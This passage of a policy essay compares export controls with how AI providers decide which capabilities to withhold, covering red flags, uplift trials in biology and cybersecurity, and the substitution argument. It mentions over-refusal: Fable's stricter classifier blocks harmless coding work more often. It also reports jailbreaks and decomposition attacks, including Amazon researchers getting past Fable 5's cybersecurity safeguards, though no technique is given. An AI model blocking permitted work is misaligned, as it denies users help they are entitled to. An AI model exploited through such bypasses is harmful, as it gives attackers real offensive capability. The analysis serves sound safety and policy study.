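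BIS issued a new rule in October 2021 that took effect in March 2022. The rule keeps the list entry but adds a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which lets companies send these tools to most countries without applying for a licence. The exception doesn't cover embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea, and it is much tighter for government customers in countries that BIS considers risky. BIS sorts government bodies into more sensitive ones, such as police forces, prisons and intelligence agencies, and less sensitive ones, such as public libraries and postal services. An exporter also loses the exception if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a system without the system owner's permission.

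The United States took more than eight years to turn the 2013 entry into a rule that security companies could work with. It spent most of that time adding purpose and recipient back into a definition based on what the code does. AI companies are now drawing much the same line. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra can still be used to find and report a bug, but their ban on writing exploits means they can't be used by a tester who needs an exploit to prove that the bug matters.

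### An AI provider's version of the rules

An AI provider could adopt most of this structure. It would begin with a short list of functions that it blocks for every ordinary user, whatever reason they give. Anthropic's policy on mass-casualty weapons already works this way. The intrusion-software episode is a good reason to keep the list short and to test each entry on defenders' normal work before adopting it. The provider could also copy the temporary codes by blocking a newly discovered capability for a fixed period while it runs tests.

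Everything off the list would stay available unless a catch-all rule applied. Writing a script that copies files from many computers to one server is routine office work. But if the user has said that the computers belong to a former employer who cancelled the user's password, the model should refuse to write it, just as the freezer company should stop its sale. The evidence may come from the conversation, uploaded files or the account's earlier activity.

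The provider would use red flags to decide when to look more closely. Like the bakery with the lasers, a self-described accountant who wants help hiding a program from antivirus software might be a red flag. Another might be someone who can't answer basic questions about a network they say they manage. The provider could ask what the work is for, send the request to a weaker model or have a person review the account. As with exports, a good explanation should resolve the concern.

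The ban on self-blinding would stop a provider from deliberately avoiding knowledge of misuse. Some business customers ask AI companies not to keep their prompts, often for sound reasons of privacy or professional secrecy. A company that offered such terms because it didn't want to see misuse would be doing what BIS warns exporters against. Automated warnings are harder to judge. If an employee's knowledge counts as the firm's, a classifier's alert that nobody reads should arguably count too. A provider that generates far more alerts than its staff can review would then "know" about a great deal of misuse it had never looked at.

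A provider would also need a way to receive outside warnings, like the notices from BIS, because governments, other AI companies and security researchers may learn about an attacker before the provider does. Someone has to be able to check that a warning is genuine and restrict the account quickly.

### Anonymous users and invented purposes

End-user controls are hard to apply to AI mainly because exporters usually know far more about their customers than AI providers do. An export order comes with a company name, a delivery address and a payment, and the exporter can check the name against the Entity List. These controls do very little against an anonymous AI user who can open another account. Verifying customers would help, but it would reduce privacy and convenience.

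Providers that sell through an API are a further step away, because they see the developer of an app but often not the people using it. Banks have a similar problem when they finance trade. The Bureau of Industry and Security recommends that banks check their customers and, "where appropriate", their customers' customers against lists of firms that have shipped high-priority goods to Russia. An AI provider could require developers to pass on a stable identifier for each user, which would let it notice repeated attempts without learning anyone's name.

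Stated purposes are also less reliable for AI providers than for exporters. BIS can let exporters take a customer's word partly because concealing or misrepresenting material facts in export documents is illegal, and the documents leave a record. Someone who tells a chatbot that they are a penetration tester (a person hired to attack a system to find its weaknesses) risks almost nothing by lying. If the provider asks a follow-up question, an attacker whose answer fails can come back with a better one. A stated harmful purpose is much stronger evidence than an innocent one, though it may come from a novelist or someone making a joke. A catch-all can therefore stop careless attackers who reveal what they are doing, but an innocent explanation should rarely be enough to unlock something on the blocked list.

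The knowledge standard is also hard to meet when a provider has many users and few of them intend harm. Suppose one in 10,000 people who ask for a certain kind of hacking help intends harm, and a red flag is 50 times as common among those people as among everyone else. The flag raises the probability of harmful intent from 0.01% to about 0.5%. Roughly 199 of every 200 people flagged are honest, so the probability for any one of them is far below "a high probability".

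Two independent flags of the same strength would raise the chance to about 20%, and three to about 93%. Real flags are rarely fully independent, so those figures are too high, but they support Narayanan and Kapoor's case for reviewing an account's whole history. They are also a reason for a provider to respond gently to a single flag. For the gravest harms, a provider can't wait for a high probability, so a catch-all can't replace the list.

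Exporters can also hold back a shipment while they make enquiries, but an AI provider supplies a continuous service in small pieces, and no single answer may be worth stopping. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed a similar problem in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips if the seller knows that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of remote computing to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Chip sellers and data centres have to investigate who owns their customers. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, because it sees no comparable threat in them. The rule also removed an entry for AI model weights that BIS had added to the control list in January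 2025 and never enforced.

Two details in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, are useful for AI providers. The licensing duty continues after the sale, so a data centre that starts with permitted customers needs a licence if it later provides enough computing to restricted ones. The limit, equal to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, applies to the combined total across linked data centres, which makes it harder for a customer to stay under it by dividing the work between sites. An AI provider could treat decomposition attacks similarly, by adding up what an account or group of linked accounts has obtained over several weeks. It would need to keep records for that long and judge which harmless-looking answers belong to the same project.

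## How much does the capability add to what an attacker could already do?

US licensing officials ask whether a shipment would make a "material contribution" to a weapon. An AI provider can ask the same about an answer and express the contribution as marginal uplift, which is the attacker's chance of success with the capability minus their chance without it, using anything else available to them.

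Both chances depend on the attacker, the task, and the attacker's time and money. The table uses invented figures for one harmful biological project with a fixed deadline.

| Attacker | Success without the model | Success with the model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.1% | 1% | 0.9 points | 10 |
| Expert | 10% | 20% | 10 points | 2 |
| State | 80% | 84% | 4 points | 1.05 |

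The novice's chance of success rises tenfold and the state's rises only slightly in relative terms, but the state gains 4 percentage points and the novice only 0.9. The number of attackers also matters. If 100 novices, five experts and one state each tried once, the model would add an average of 0.9 successes among the novices, 0.5 among the experts and 0.04 for the state. Novices would then look like the main problem, unless a state's weapon would do far more damage than theirs.

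Nobody has real figures of this kind, but Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) expect a similar pattern. In their review of the evidence, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, they write that lone actors mainly gain information and troubleshooting help. States may gain less in relative terms, but a modest improvement could matter more when combined with specialist staff and automated laboratories. They recommend reporting uplift separately for each group.

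Most trials recruit only novices. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) defend this choice in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). They argue that skilled people can already plan an attack, and that company safety policies mostly concern whether a model enables people who could not. That is a fair reading of the policies, but recruiting only novices leaves out experts, who gain the most percentage points in the example above. It also leaves a gap in the case for Fable 5's broad biology safeguard. Anthropic justified that safeguard partly by concern about "well-resourced malicious actors", and a trial with undergraduates provides little evidence about them.

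### Choosing the baseline

The test comes from the debate over open-weight models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging these models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. Their framework has six steps:

1. Name the threat, the likely attackers and their resources.
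2. Describe the risk that exists without the model.
3. Describe the defences that exist without it.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds risk.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

The steps on defences are easy to forget. Better phishing emails, for example, add little risk if mail filters still stop them. When Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found six incomplete. They note that the framework doesn't weigh risks against benefits, so it can't settle a release decision alone, and that it covers only risks someone has already thought of.

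Two careful assessors can still reach different answers if they choose different baselines. Reflection AI, which develops open-weight models, ran a small trial before releasing its model Beam. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 20 people without science backgrounds had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model. Because nobody worked without AI, the trial could suggest whether Beam adds anything to Kimi K3, but not whether either model adds anything to a search engine. The result was not statistically significant.

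Reflection's baseline makes sense for its own decision, since attackers could already download Kimi K3. But most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

When a provider falls back to its own weaker model for blocked requests, the baseline includes that model. Blocking a request to Fable 5 prevents only the harm that Fable 5 could add to what an attacker can already do with Opus 4.8 and other available resources. Testing Fable 5 against the internet alone would overstate the benefit of blocking.

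### Question sets

The easiest evidence to collect is a model's score on questions written by specialists. Beam scored 61% on a test of practical knowledge about human pathogens, compared with a reference score of 31%, which was above the median for expert biologists answering questions in their own fields. On a virology troubleshooting test, Beam scored 52%, compared with 21% for experts.

These results are less alarming than they sound because all 13 models that Reflection ran on the pathogen test beat the expert reference, scoring from 48% to 61%. Beam's lead over other available models was tiny. The *Beam Model Technical Report* also cautions that such tests don't show whether a model can improve anyone's work in a laboratory.

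A question set tests the model alone, so it doesn't directly measure uplift, which is how much the model helps a person using it. Specialists write the questions in precise technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), models working alone scored 49% on a molecular biology test, but novices using models scored 25%.

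If a model still can't answer the test questions after testers have tried hard to get its best work, it is unlikely to help an attacker much. A low score is therefore often more useful than a high one, which is mainly a reason to run a better test.

### Trials with people

Randomised trials come closest to the definition because they measure both success rates. Even so, the *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label for such studies because the term does not specify the design, the quantity being estimated or the direction of the effect.

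*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial, which took place in Massachusetts between June and August 2025. It recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks, participants attempted five tasks that together represent the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was one used to deliver gene therapies. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials. One group had the internet, and the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers.

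Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. Participants with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant in the full group. They also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. An analysis designed after the trial pooled the tasks and estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

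The trial's result is weak evidence that models don't help. Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Because so few people finished, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result does make a very large effect unlikely for those models and users.

The participants' records suggest some reasons for the small effect. Models often produced wrong genetic sequences and recommended wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling living cells is easier to learn by watching.

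Zhang and colleagues found much larger effects on computer-based work. Ten people without science or engineering backgrounds answered biology questions, alternating between working with models and with only the internet. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, worked on longer problems, each under only one of these conditions. Access to models raised average accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, an increase of about 3.4-fold. The study's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio.

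Novices using AI models outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores for comparison. On the pathogen test, novices with models scored 41%, compared with 10% for novices without them and 31% for experts. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this doesn't mean that a novice with a model is better than a virologist.

The exception was a long virology problem, on which people without models scored 58% and people with them scored 53%. Everyone had received the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed most of the models' advantage. A missing instruction and some refusals by the models also made the result harder to interpret. If the researchers are right, much of the uplift on this kind of task comes from finding the right source, which matters less for an attacker who already knows the literature.

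Chan and colleagues warn against directly comparing estimates from such different studies. They also report the argument, from a later analysis, that the laboratory trials understate the risk, because hands-on knowledge is less of a barrier than people assume and newer models can guide a user accurately through a demanding virology procedure. Even if the guidance is accurate, only another trial could show how many novices would succeed with it.

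### Setting a threshold before the trial

Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, studied attack planning on a larger scale. They collected plans from 527 participants, most of whom had taken at least one relevant college course. Some used a search engine, some used an unreleased model, and some planned without the model on the first day and revised their plans with it on the second. Experts scored the plans without knowing which had involved the model.

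The team had defined "material uplift" beforehand as an improvement on at least one measure that was statistically significant and equal to at least 10% of the scoring scale. The improvement also had to appear both when people planned from scratch and when they revised.

Only the radiological plans met this standard. The biological and nuclear plans showed no material uplift, and the non-scientific parts of the chemical plans improved somewhat when people revised them. Yet experts rated the model's teaching as expert-level in 69% of the chemical cases and 19% of the biological ones. A model can therefore give expert-level explanations without measurably improving people's plans.

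Amazon responded to the radiological result by retraining the model and updating its content filter. In a second round of testing, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. Testing the safeguarded product as well as the raw model is a good use of a trial. However, the standard for failing a model is strict. A model that helped greatly with new plans but not with revisions would pass, and the statistical corrections for testing many measures at once make real effects easier to miss. The reviewers also had to guess whether a plan would work, since nobody could ethically carry one out.

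Earlier trials were smaller and mostly found no clear effect. Gupta and colleagues list a 2024 exercise with 15 teams by the research organisation RAND, which found no significant difference, and an OpenAI study of 100 people, which found at most a mild effect. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 improved results 2.53-fold in a trial with only eight to ten people per group.

### Comparing the model with specialised tools

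Some developers use the baseline to set a test's pass mark. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), which covers a biology model that the company offers only to approved organisations, describes two such tests.

In one test, the model designs DNA sequences that should bind strongly to proteins that control genes. OpenAI compared its designs with those of Ledidi, a free design program, and said it would consider the model's ability significant if its designs won 80% of the time. They won about 14% of the time. A model that matched Ledidi would win about half the time, so the 80% threshold requires a clear advantage over a tool anyone can already use.

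The other test gives the model five similar proteins, only one of which binds to its target. A leading prediction program has already rated all five as likely to bind, so the model has to do better than that program. OpenAI's threshold for concern was 50%, and the model scored about 3%. The model was not told that only one protein binds, which made the task harder than a one-in-five guess.

OpenAI chose 50% because errors compound over a long project. A five-step project succeeds about 3% of the time if each step works half the time, and about 59% of the time if each step works 90% of the time. That argument supports a fairly high threshold, but not 50% in particular. A tool that raised the chance of picking the right protein from one in five to two in five would fall below the threshold, even though it would halve the average number of experiments a laboratory needed.

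Tests against specialised tools also don't measure how much the model helps someone who can't run those tools. A chatbot that performs worse than Ledidi might still teach a novice to use Ledidi, or operate it for the novice. OpenAI did not rely on these two results alone, and treated the model as having High biological capability, the level below Critical in its safety framework.

Anthropic asked several models to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a simple virus used to carry gene therapies. The correct answers came from unpublished experiments by the company Dyno Therapeutics. Anthropic had not trained its general Mythos-class models for this task, but they outperformed protein language models, which are built specifically for work on proteins.

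That is direct evidence that a general model can add something to the specialised tools in the comparison, but less direct evidence about weapons. Anthropic describes shell assembly as the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, and predicting it correctly is still far from making a working virus. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic did not say in its announcement what score would have been worrying.

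### Astra and the Critical level

Software allows more direct tests, because researchers can run an exploit safely on their own computers and see whether it works. Under its safety framework, OpenAI treats a model's cybersecurity capability as Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws and build working exploits for them, at every level of severity, in many well-protected critical systems without human help.
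- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach this level. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol while generating much less text, and it found and used two flaws nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

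OpenAI's explanation of the decision matches the first condition. The published examples cover one browser and one operating system, so readers have to take "many" partly on trust. Still, they are much stronger evidence than a quiz score, because the model did the dangerous task itself.

Both conditions describe what the model can do, not how much it adds to what an attacker could already do. For a novice the two are nearly the same, because someone who could never have written such an exploit gains almost everything the model can do alone. A government hacking team can already write such exploits, so it would gain mainly speed and lower cost. Measuring this gain would require a trial in which experienced attackers worked with and without Astra.

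Expert-led exercises are good at showing that something is possible, which is where large trials are weak. But a few successes chosen by skilled testers don't show how often an ordinary user would succeed.

### Deciding on incomplete evidence

Providers will nearly always have to base their decisions on proxies, measurable stand-ins for the harm. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the trial ended, and by then the companies had newer models. Reflection had only begun laboratory trials when it described Beam's safety tests, and it intends the trials for more capable models.

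A proxy deserves more weight the closer it is to the harmful act. Astra's exploits require little inference about what an attacker could do, the viral-shell result requires much more, and a score on a question set requires the most. A weaker proxy can still justify withholding a capability if the possible harm is grave and the model clearly beats the tools attackers already have at a step that holds attackers back.

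If a provider remains uncertain how much a capability would help an attacker, either legitimate users or the public bear the consequences. Anthropic made Fable 5's first biology safeguard broad because it was "no longer certain" that blocking a narrow set of bioweapons questions was enough, so honest biologists lost some legitimate help. With an open-weight release like Beam, the public bears the risk, because nobody can recall the weights if the tests were wrong.

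Researchers disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. Kapoor and colleagues hold that an incomplete study doesn't by itself demonstrate added risk. Zhang and colleagues want developers and governments either to show that models don't make dangerous biology meaningfully easier or to add much stronger safeguards.

A provider can reasonably choose between these positions based on how severe the harm could be. For weapons that could kill thousands, a lack of evidence about uplift should count against offering the capability, because the provider can lift a block later if it proves unnecessary, whereas an attack is irreversible. For lesser harms, the provider should have some evidence of uplift before it takes a useful function away from everyone.

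In both cases the provider should pay for the testing, because only it can test a model before release. It should also set its thresholds in advance, as Amazon did, and name a date for reviewing any block based on a proxy. Otherwise the people who lose access can't tell whether the block is a temporary precaution or a permanent rule.

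## Is withholding worthwhile when other tools can do the same job?

Marginal uplift is the help a model gives an attacker beyond what other available tools provide, so it falls to zero once another tool does the job equally well. Providers can therefore argue against withholding a capability that attackers can get elsewhere, because refusing stops none of them and deprives honest customers of a useful function.

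Anthropic made this argument to the US government in June 2026, when officials wanted it to withdraw Fable 5. The logic is sound, but the conclusion depends on what counts as the same help and whether attackers can actually get it. Export officials have a formal test for both questions.

### The foreign-availability test

A US manufacturer may object that a licence requirement is pointless because foreign competitors sell the same product. Part 768 of the Export Administration Regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, tells officials how to check. The objection succeeds only if the competing product meets four criteria:

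- It comes from a source outside the United States.
- It is available in fact, meaning that the destination country makes it or can get it from a third country.
- It is of comparable quality, which covers function, technical approach, performance, service life and any other attribute that led to the control.
- It exists in sufficient quantity to make the US control ineffective.

The manufacturer submits evidence, such as foreign catalogues, sales receipts or a sample of the rival product, and the Secretary of Commerce decides within four months. If the objection succeeds, the government normally drops the requirement for that product and for similar but less sophisticated ones. The President can keep the control on national security grounds, initially for six months. During that time, the government must try to negotiate an end to the supply with the countries providing the alternative, and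 the control ends if the talks fail.

The text in force on 26 June 2026 still lists Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, now NATO members, alongside Russia and China, and refers to a Cold War export-control group that no longer exists. Congress replaced the statute behind it in 2018, but the U.S. Code still requires a process for assessing comparable foreign items. According to a neighbouring section, unilateral controls on widely available items "generally are less effective".

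Even within export control, the test covers only national security controls, and a 1996 presidential order exempted encryption products. Under that order, which Justia reproduces, officials may consider whether foreign encryption is just as good, but they don't have to act on the answer.

An AI provider could use the same criteria, except that the substitute should come from a source it doesn't control. A company can't fairly excuse one product by citing another that it could also restrict.

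### The order against Fable 5

Two days after Fable 5's public release, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that his researchers had got past the model's cybersecurity safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy mentioned this on a call about something else, and that officials sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that other companies' models worried him too. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had already told Anthropic about the problem.

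Accounts conflict about what happened the next day, Friday 12 June. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official said the administration had spent hours trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m., allowed 90 minutes and gave no details of the threat. According to Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source close to the company denied any refusal.

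At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States and including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the restriction the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

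The government's case went beyond the examples in Amazon's report. An official told Axios that other models were not a comparable threat because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that the workaround gave access to the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. According to Nolan, the news site Semafor reported that officials also suspected that a China-linked group had already used the bypass, but said it was unclear what evidence they had. Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had not raised Chinese access with the company.

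Trust was already low. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that Anthropic had given Mythos to a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior official who described the controls to Politico as "a last resort".

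Anthropic replied with the substitution argument in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It described the flaws in the demonstration as minor and previously known, and said that other public models could find them without a bypass. It also argued that if governments recalled models over narrow jailbreaks like this one, no frontier provider could release anything.

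Talks had reached an impasse by the following Tuesday, but the two sides kept working together. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos again. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with the stricter classifier, which also blocks harmless coding work more often.

### Comparing outputs or comparing models

During the suspension, Anthropic tested whether other models could do what Fable had done. It found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, could all identify the flaws described in Amazon's report. Fable had also produced code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model tested could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

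Those results strongly support Anthropic's claim about the flaws in the report, but they don't address the government's worry that the same bypass might reach more dangerous abilities. Both could be right, because Anthropic was comparing outputs while officials were comparing models, and a model may be far more capable than its rivals overall and still offer no advantage on a particular task.

The bypass should be judged by the most dangerous thing it could unlock, which may be worse than anything in the first report. Anthropic concluded that the bypass exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, and said that researchers at the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre had found both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response didn't fit what the report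 contained.

Officials have published no evidence for their broader claim. Just Security noted that the government had not released the order, its reasons or its legal basis. By contrast, when a President keeps a control despite foreign availability, Part 768 requires the government to publish the basis for the decision and an estimate of its economic cost.

On the public evidence, Anthropic had the better case, although it ran the tests itself and had a lot of revenue at stake. The officials' caution on the first day is easier to defend than the form it took, because nobody could have established in an afternoon how far a new bypass reached. But Anthropic could have sent all of Fable's cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 while testers investigated, which would have left most customers unaffected.

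The eventual fix is odd because flagged requests still go to Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws. For those flaws, the block takes almost nothing away from an attacker. It may still be useful if the technique could later lead to something worse, but the precaution inconveniences programmers every day.

### One flaw at two dates

After the redeployment, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks. One of its measures, capability gain, is how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond what they can do with the tools they already have. If it takes them no further, the scoring stops and the finding counts as informational.

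The draft illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging tool used in a huge range of software. If someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and got it to find Log4Shell before any other tool could, they would have gained a way into computers around the world, so the jailbreak would rate as serious. A jailbreak that produced the same output today would provide zero capability gain, because the flaw is famous and every scanner detects it.

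Once criminals know how to exploit a security flaw, withholding the model's answer won't protect any computers that still have the flaw. This is a good reason to put an expiry date on a block. Criminals can still do harm by attacking those computers, but the model's answer would give them no extra help.

Anthropic uses the same idea to decide what Fable may do. It aims to block Fable from finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find, and to allow it to find those they can. In theory, the restricted area shrinks as other models improve. But a classifier has to act before anyone knows what Fable will find, so its decision is based on a guess from the difficulty of the task.

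### Substitutes that are worse, dearer or less private

A test can show that another model is able to find a flaw without showing how often it succeeds. Suppose each attempt costs an attacker $20 in computing and checking. If the withheld model works half the time, a success costs $40 on average. If the substitute works one time in 50, a success costs $1,000. Withholding the better model then makes each success 25 times as expensive, even though the substitute can do the same job.

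A government agency would hardly notice that difference, but a thief looking for easy targets might give up. The need for skill also deters some attackers more than others. The chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker told Fortune that he had used a weaker Claude model to take over a machine with ransomware, but he is an expert, and a beginner using the same model might have failed.

Substitutes also differ in how much monitoring their users face. A closed competitor may keep records and ban suspicious accounts, so a criminal who switches to one takes some risk. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, partly to investigate jailbreaks. Someone who runs an open-weight model on private computers faces no such monitoring. Unmonitored substitutes weaken the case for withholding, because a provider that turns attackers away loses the chance to notice them and warn their targets.

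A provider that argues against withholding a capability because other tools can do the same job should report success rates, costs and the skill required. A list of models that managed the task once is a start, but it doesn't show that they do it comparably well.

### How much time withholding buys

Withholding a capability gives defenders time before a substitute exists for attackers to use, even if that substitute will be just as good. The value of that time depends on how quickly defenders can use it.

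Suppose defenders repair 10% of the remaining vulnerable computers each month. A six-month delay then nearly halves the number of targets, leaving about 53% still vulnerable. If defenders repair only 2% a month, as might happen with factory equipment that is hard to switch off, about 89% are still vulnerable after the same delay.

Defenders can work faster if they have the capability while others don't. Anthropic gave Mythos to 12 companies so they could find and fix flaws in their own software, and later added about 40 more. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports that an August 2026 letter backed by OpenAI and Anthropic called this period the "defenders' window".

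Withholding a capability permanently stops being useful once an open-weight model catches up. The best open-weight models are now some months behind the best closed ones, but the gap varies widely between tasks. By June, the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could already find the flaws in Amazon's report. There may also be no gap on written questions about pathogens, where the open-weight Beam narrowly led the models that Reflection AI compared.

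The gap was clearer for the most advanced hacking. In June, Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws, and the administration official who spoke to Axios also rated it above its rivals. The availability of other tools was therefore a good reason to let Fable find simple flaws, but not to give everyone the full abilities of Mythos.

Governments expect such advantages to be short-lived. In a joint statement reported by NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*, officials told businesses to plan for a timeline of months, not years. For each capability it withholds, a provider should measure the gap between its own model and other available tools, and measure it again whenever a strong open-weight model appears.

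### When every provider cites the others

Suppose three companies sell models that can write a certain kind of exploit. Each considers blocking it but decides that a block would be useless because the other two models would still write it. Each is right about the effect of blocking it alone, but the three companies together could have denied the capability to most attackers.

The argument against withholding is much stronger when the substitute is permanent. A published method or a downloadable model will remain available whatever the three companies do, but a competitor's closed service can change at any time. The substitute must also be available to ordinary users. GPT-6 Astra can write exploits, but it shouldn't count as a substitute because OpenAI doesn't let ordinary users ask it to.

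Under Part 768, a President who overrides a finding of foreign availability gets a limited time to persuade other suppliers to stop supplying the item. A provider could handle the cases in between in a similar way, by blocking a capability for six months, sharing its evidence with competitors and asking them to block it too. If they refused, or if a good open-weight substitute appeared, the provider could lift the block.

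A related problem is that small increases in risk add up. If each new model raises an attacker's chance of success by one percentage point over the last, no single release looks dangerous, but ten of them add ten points. Export officials face this risk when they approve sales one at a time, so under Part 768 they must not let individual approvals add up to enough to defeat the control. An AI provider could compare each model both with today's tools and with those available on a fixed earlier date. The first comparison shows what a block could still achieve, and the second shows how much total risk the industry has added since that date.

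### Honest users can switch too

If an equally good tool is available, a refusal harms honest users less because they can switch to that tool. People who argue against withholding because attackers can switch often overlook this.

A simple model includes both attackers and honest users. Let *H* be the harm attackers would do with the capability, and *B* its value to honest users, if neither group had another source. Let *a* be the share of the harm that attackers could still do with substitutes, and *u* the share of the value that honest users could still get. Withholding prevents *H*(1 − *a*) of harm. It loses *B*(1 − *u*) of value and adds *C*, the burden of running the safeguard and interrupting unrelated harmless work. The table uses invented values of 100 for *H*, 40 for *B* and 5 for *C*.

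| Harm still possible (*a*) | Value still available (*u*) | Harm prevented | Cost of withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100 | 45 |
| 90% | 90% | 10 | 9 |
| 98% | 70% | 2 | 17 |
| 50% | 90% | 50 | 9 |

When both groups can switch to other tools equally well, the harm prevented and the value lost shrink together, so withholding matters less but isn't clearly wrong. But interruptions remain just as disruptive, so they become the deciding factor in more cases as substitutes improve. This is why the extra false positives from Fable's new classifier are a stronger objection to it than the loss of the simple flaw-finding it was meant to block.

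The argument against withholding is strongest when attackers can switch tools more easily than honest users. Businesses often can't change models quickly. Greenberg Traurig advised companies that had lost access to Fable to check their internal policies, customer commitments and data-handling rules before moving work to another model, and criminals don't need to make these checks. But a company can openly buy from a monitored competitor that a criminal would avoid, so a provider has to consider which substitutes each group would actually use.

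### The cryptography restrictions

Anthropic and OpenAI faced a harder version of the problem in December 2026, when they announced that their researchers, working separately with unreleased models, had discovered mathematical flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security relies on (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers.

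Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about the encryption flaws their models found, and they restricted access to the findings. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the companies won't publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

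A secret is less likely to last when other tools can uncover it. Two companies reached such findings independently, so a third may too, and their statement acknowledged that "American labs are not the only research labs". Withholding can still delay attackers, because they can't use a discovery that others have yet to make. Neither company has released the model that made its findings, and by acting together they have avoided using each other as an excuse to do so.

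Delay is also unusually valuable here because organisations can use the time to move to the post-quantum standards, which already exist. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended. Many others will take longer, so a few months of secrecy won't protect everyone.

Anthropic made a different choice in July, when the risk was lower, and published its findings. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures, and another on a simplified version of the widely used cipher AES. Publishing helped cryptographers avoid a weak design, and it gave attackers nothing they could immediately exploit because neither attack affected systems in use.

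Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT, supports careful disclosure but objects to slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that nobody can assume discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. If other researchers are going to find the same weaknesses, a pause by the American companies would mainly delay the warning to defenders. Restricting the details after a discovery is different, because defenders can still get the warning while attackers have to do the mathematics themselves.

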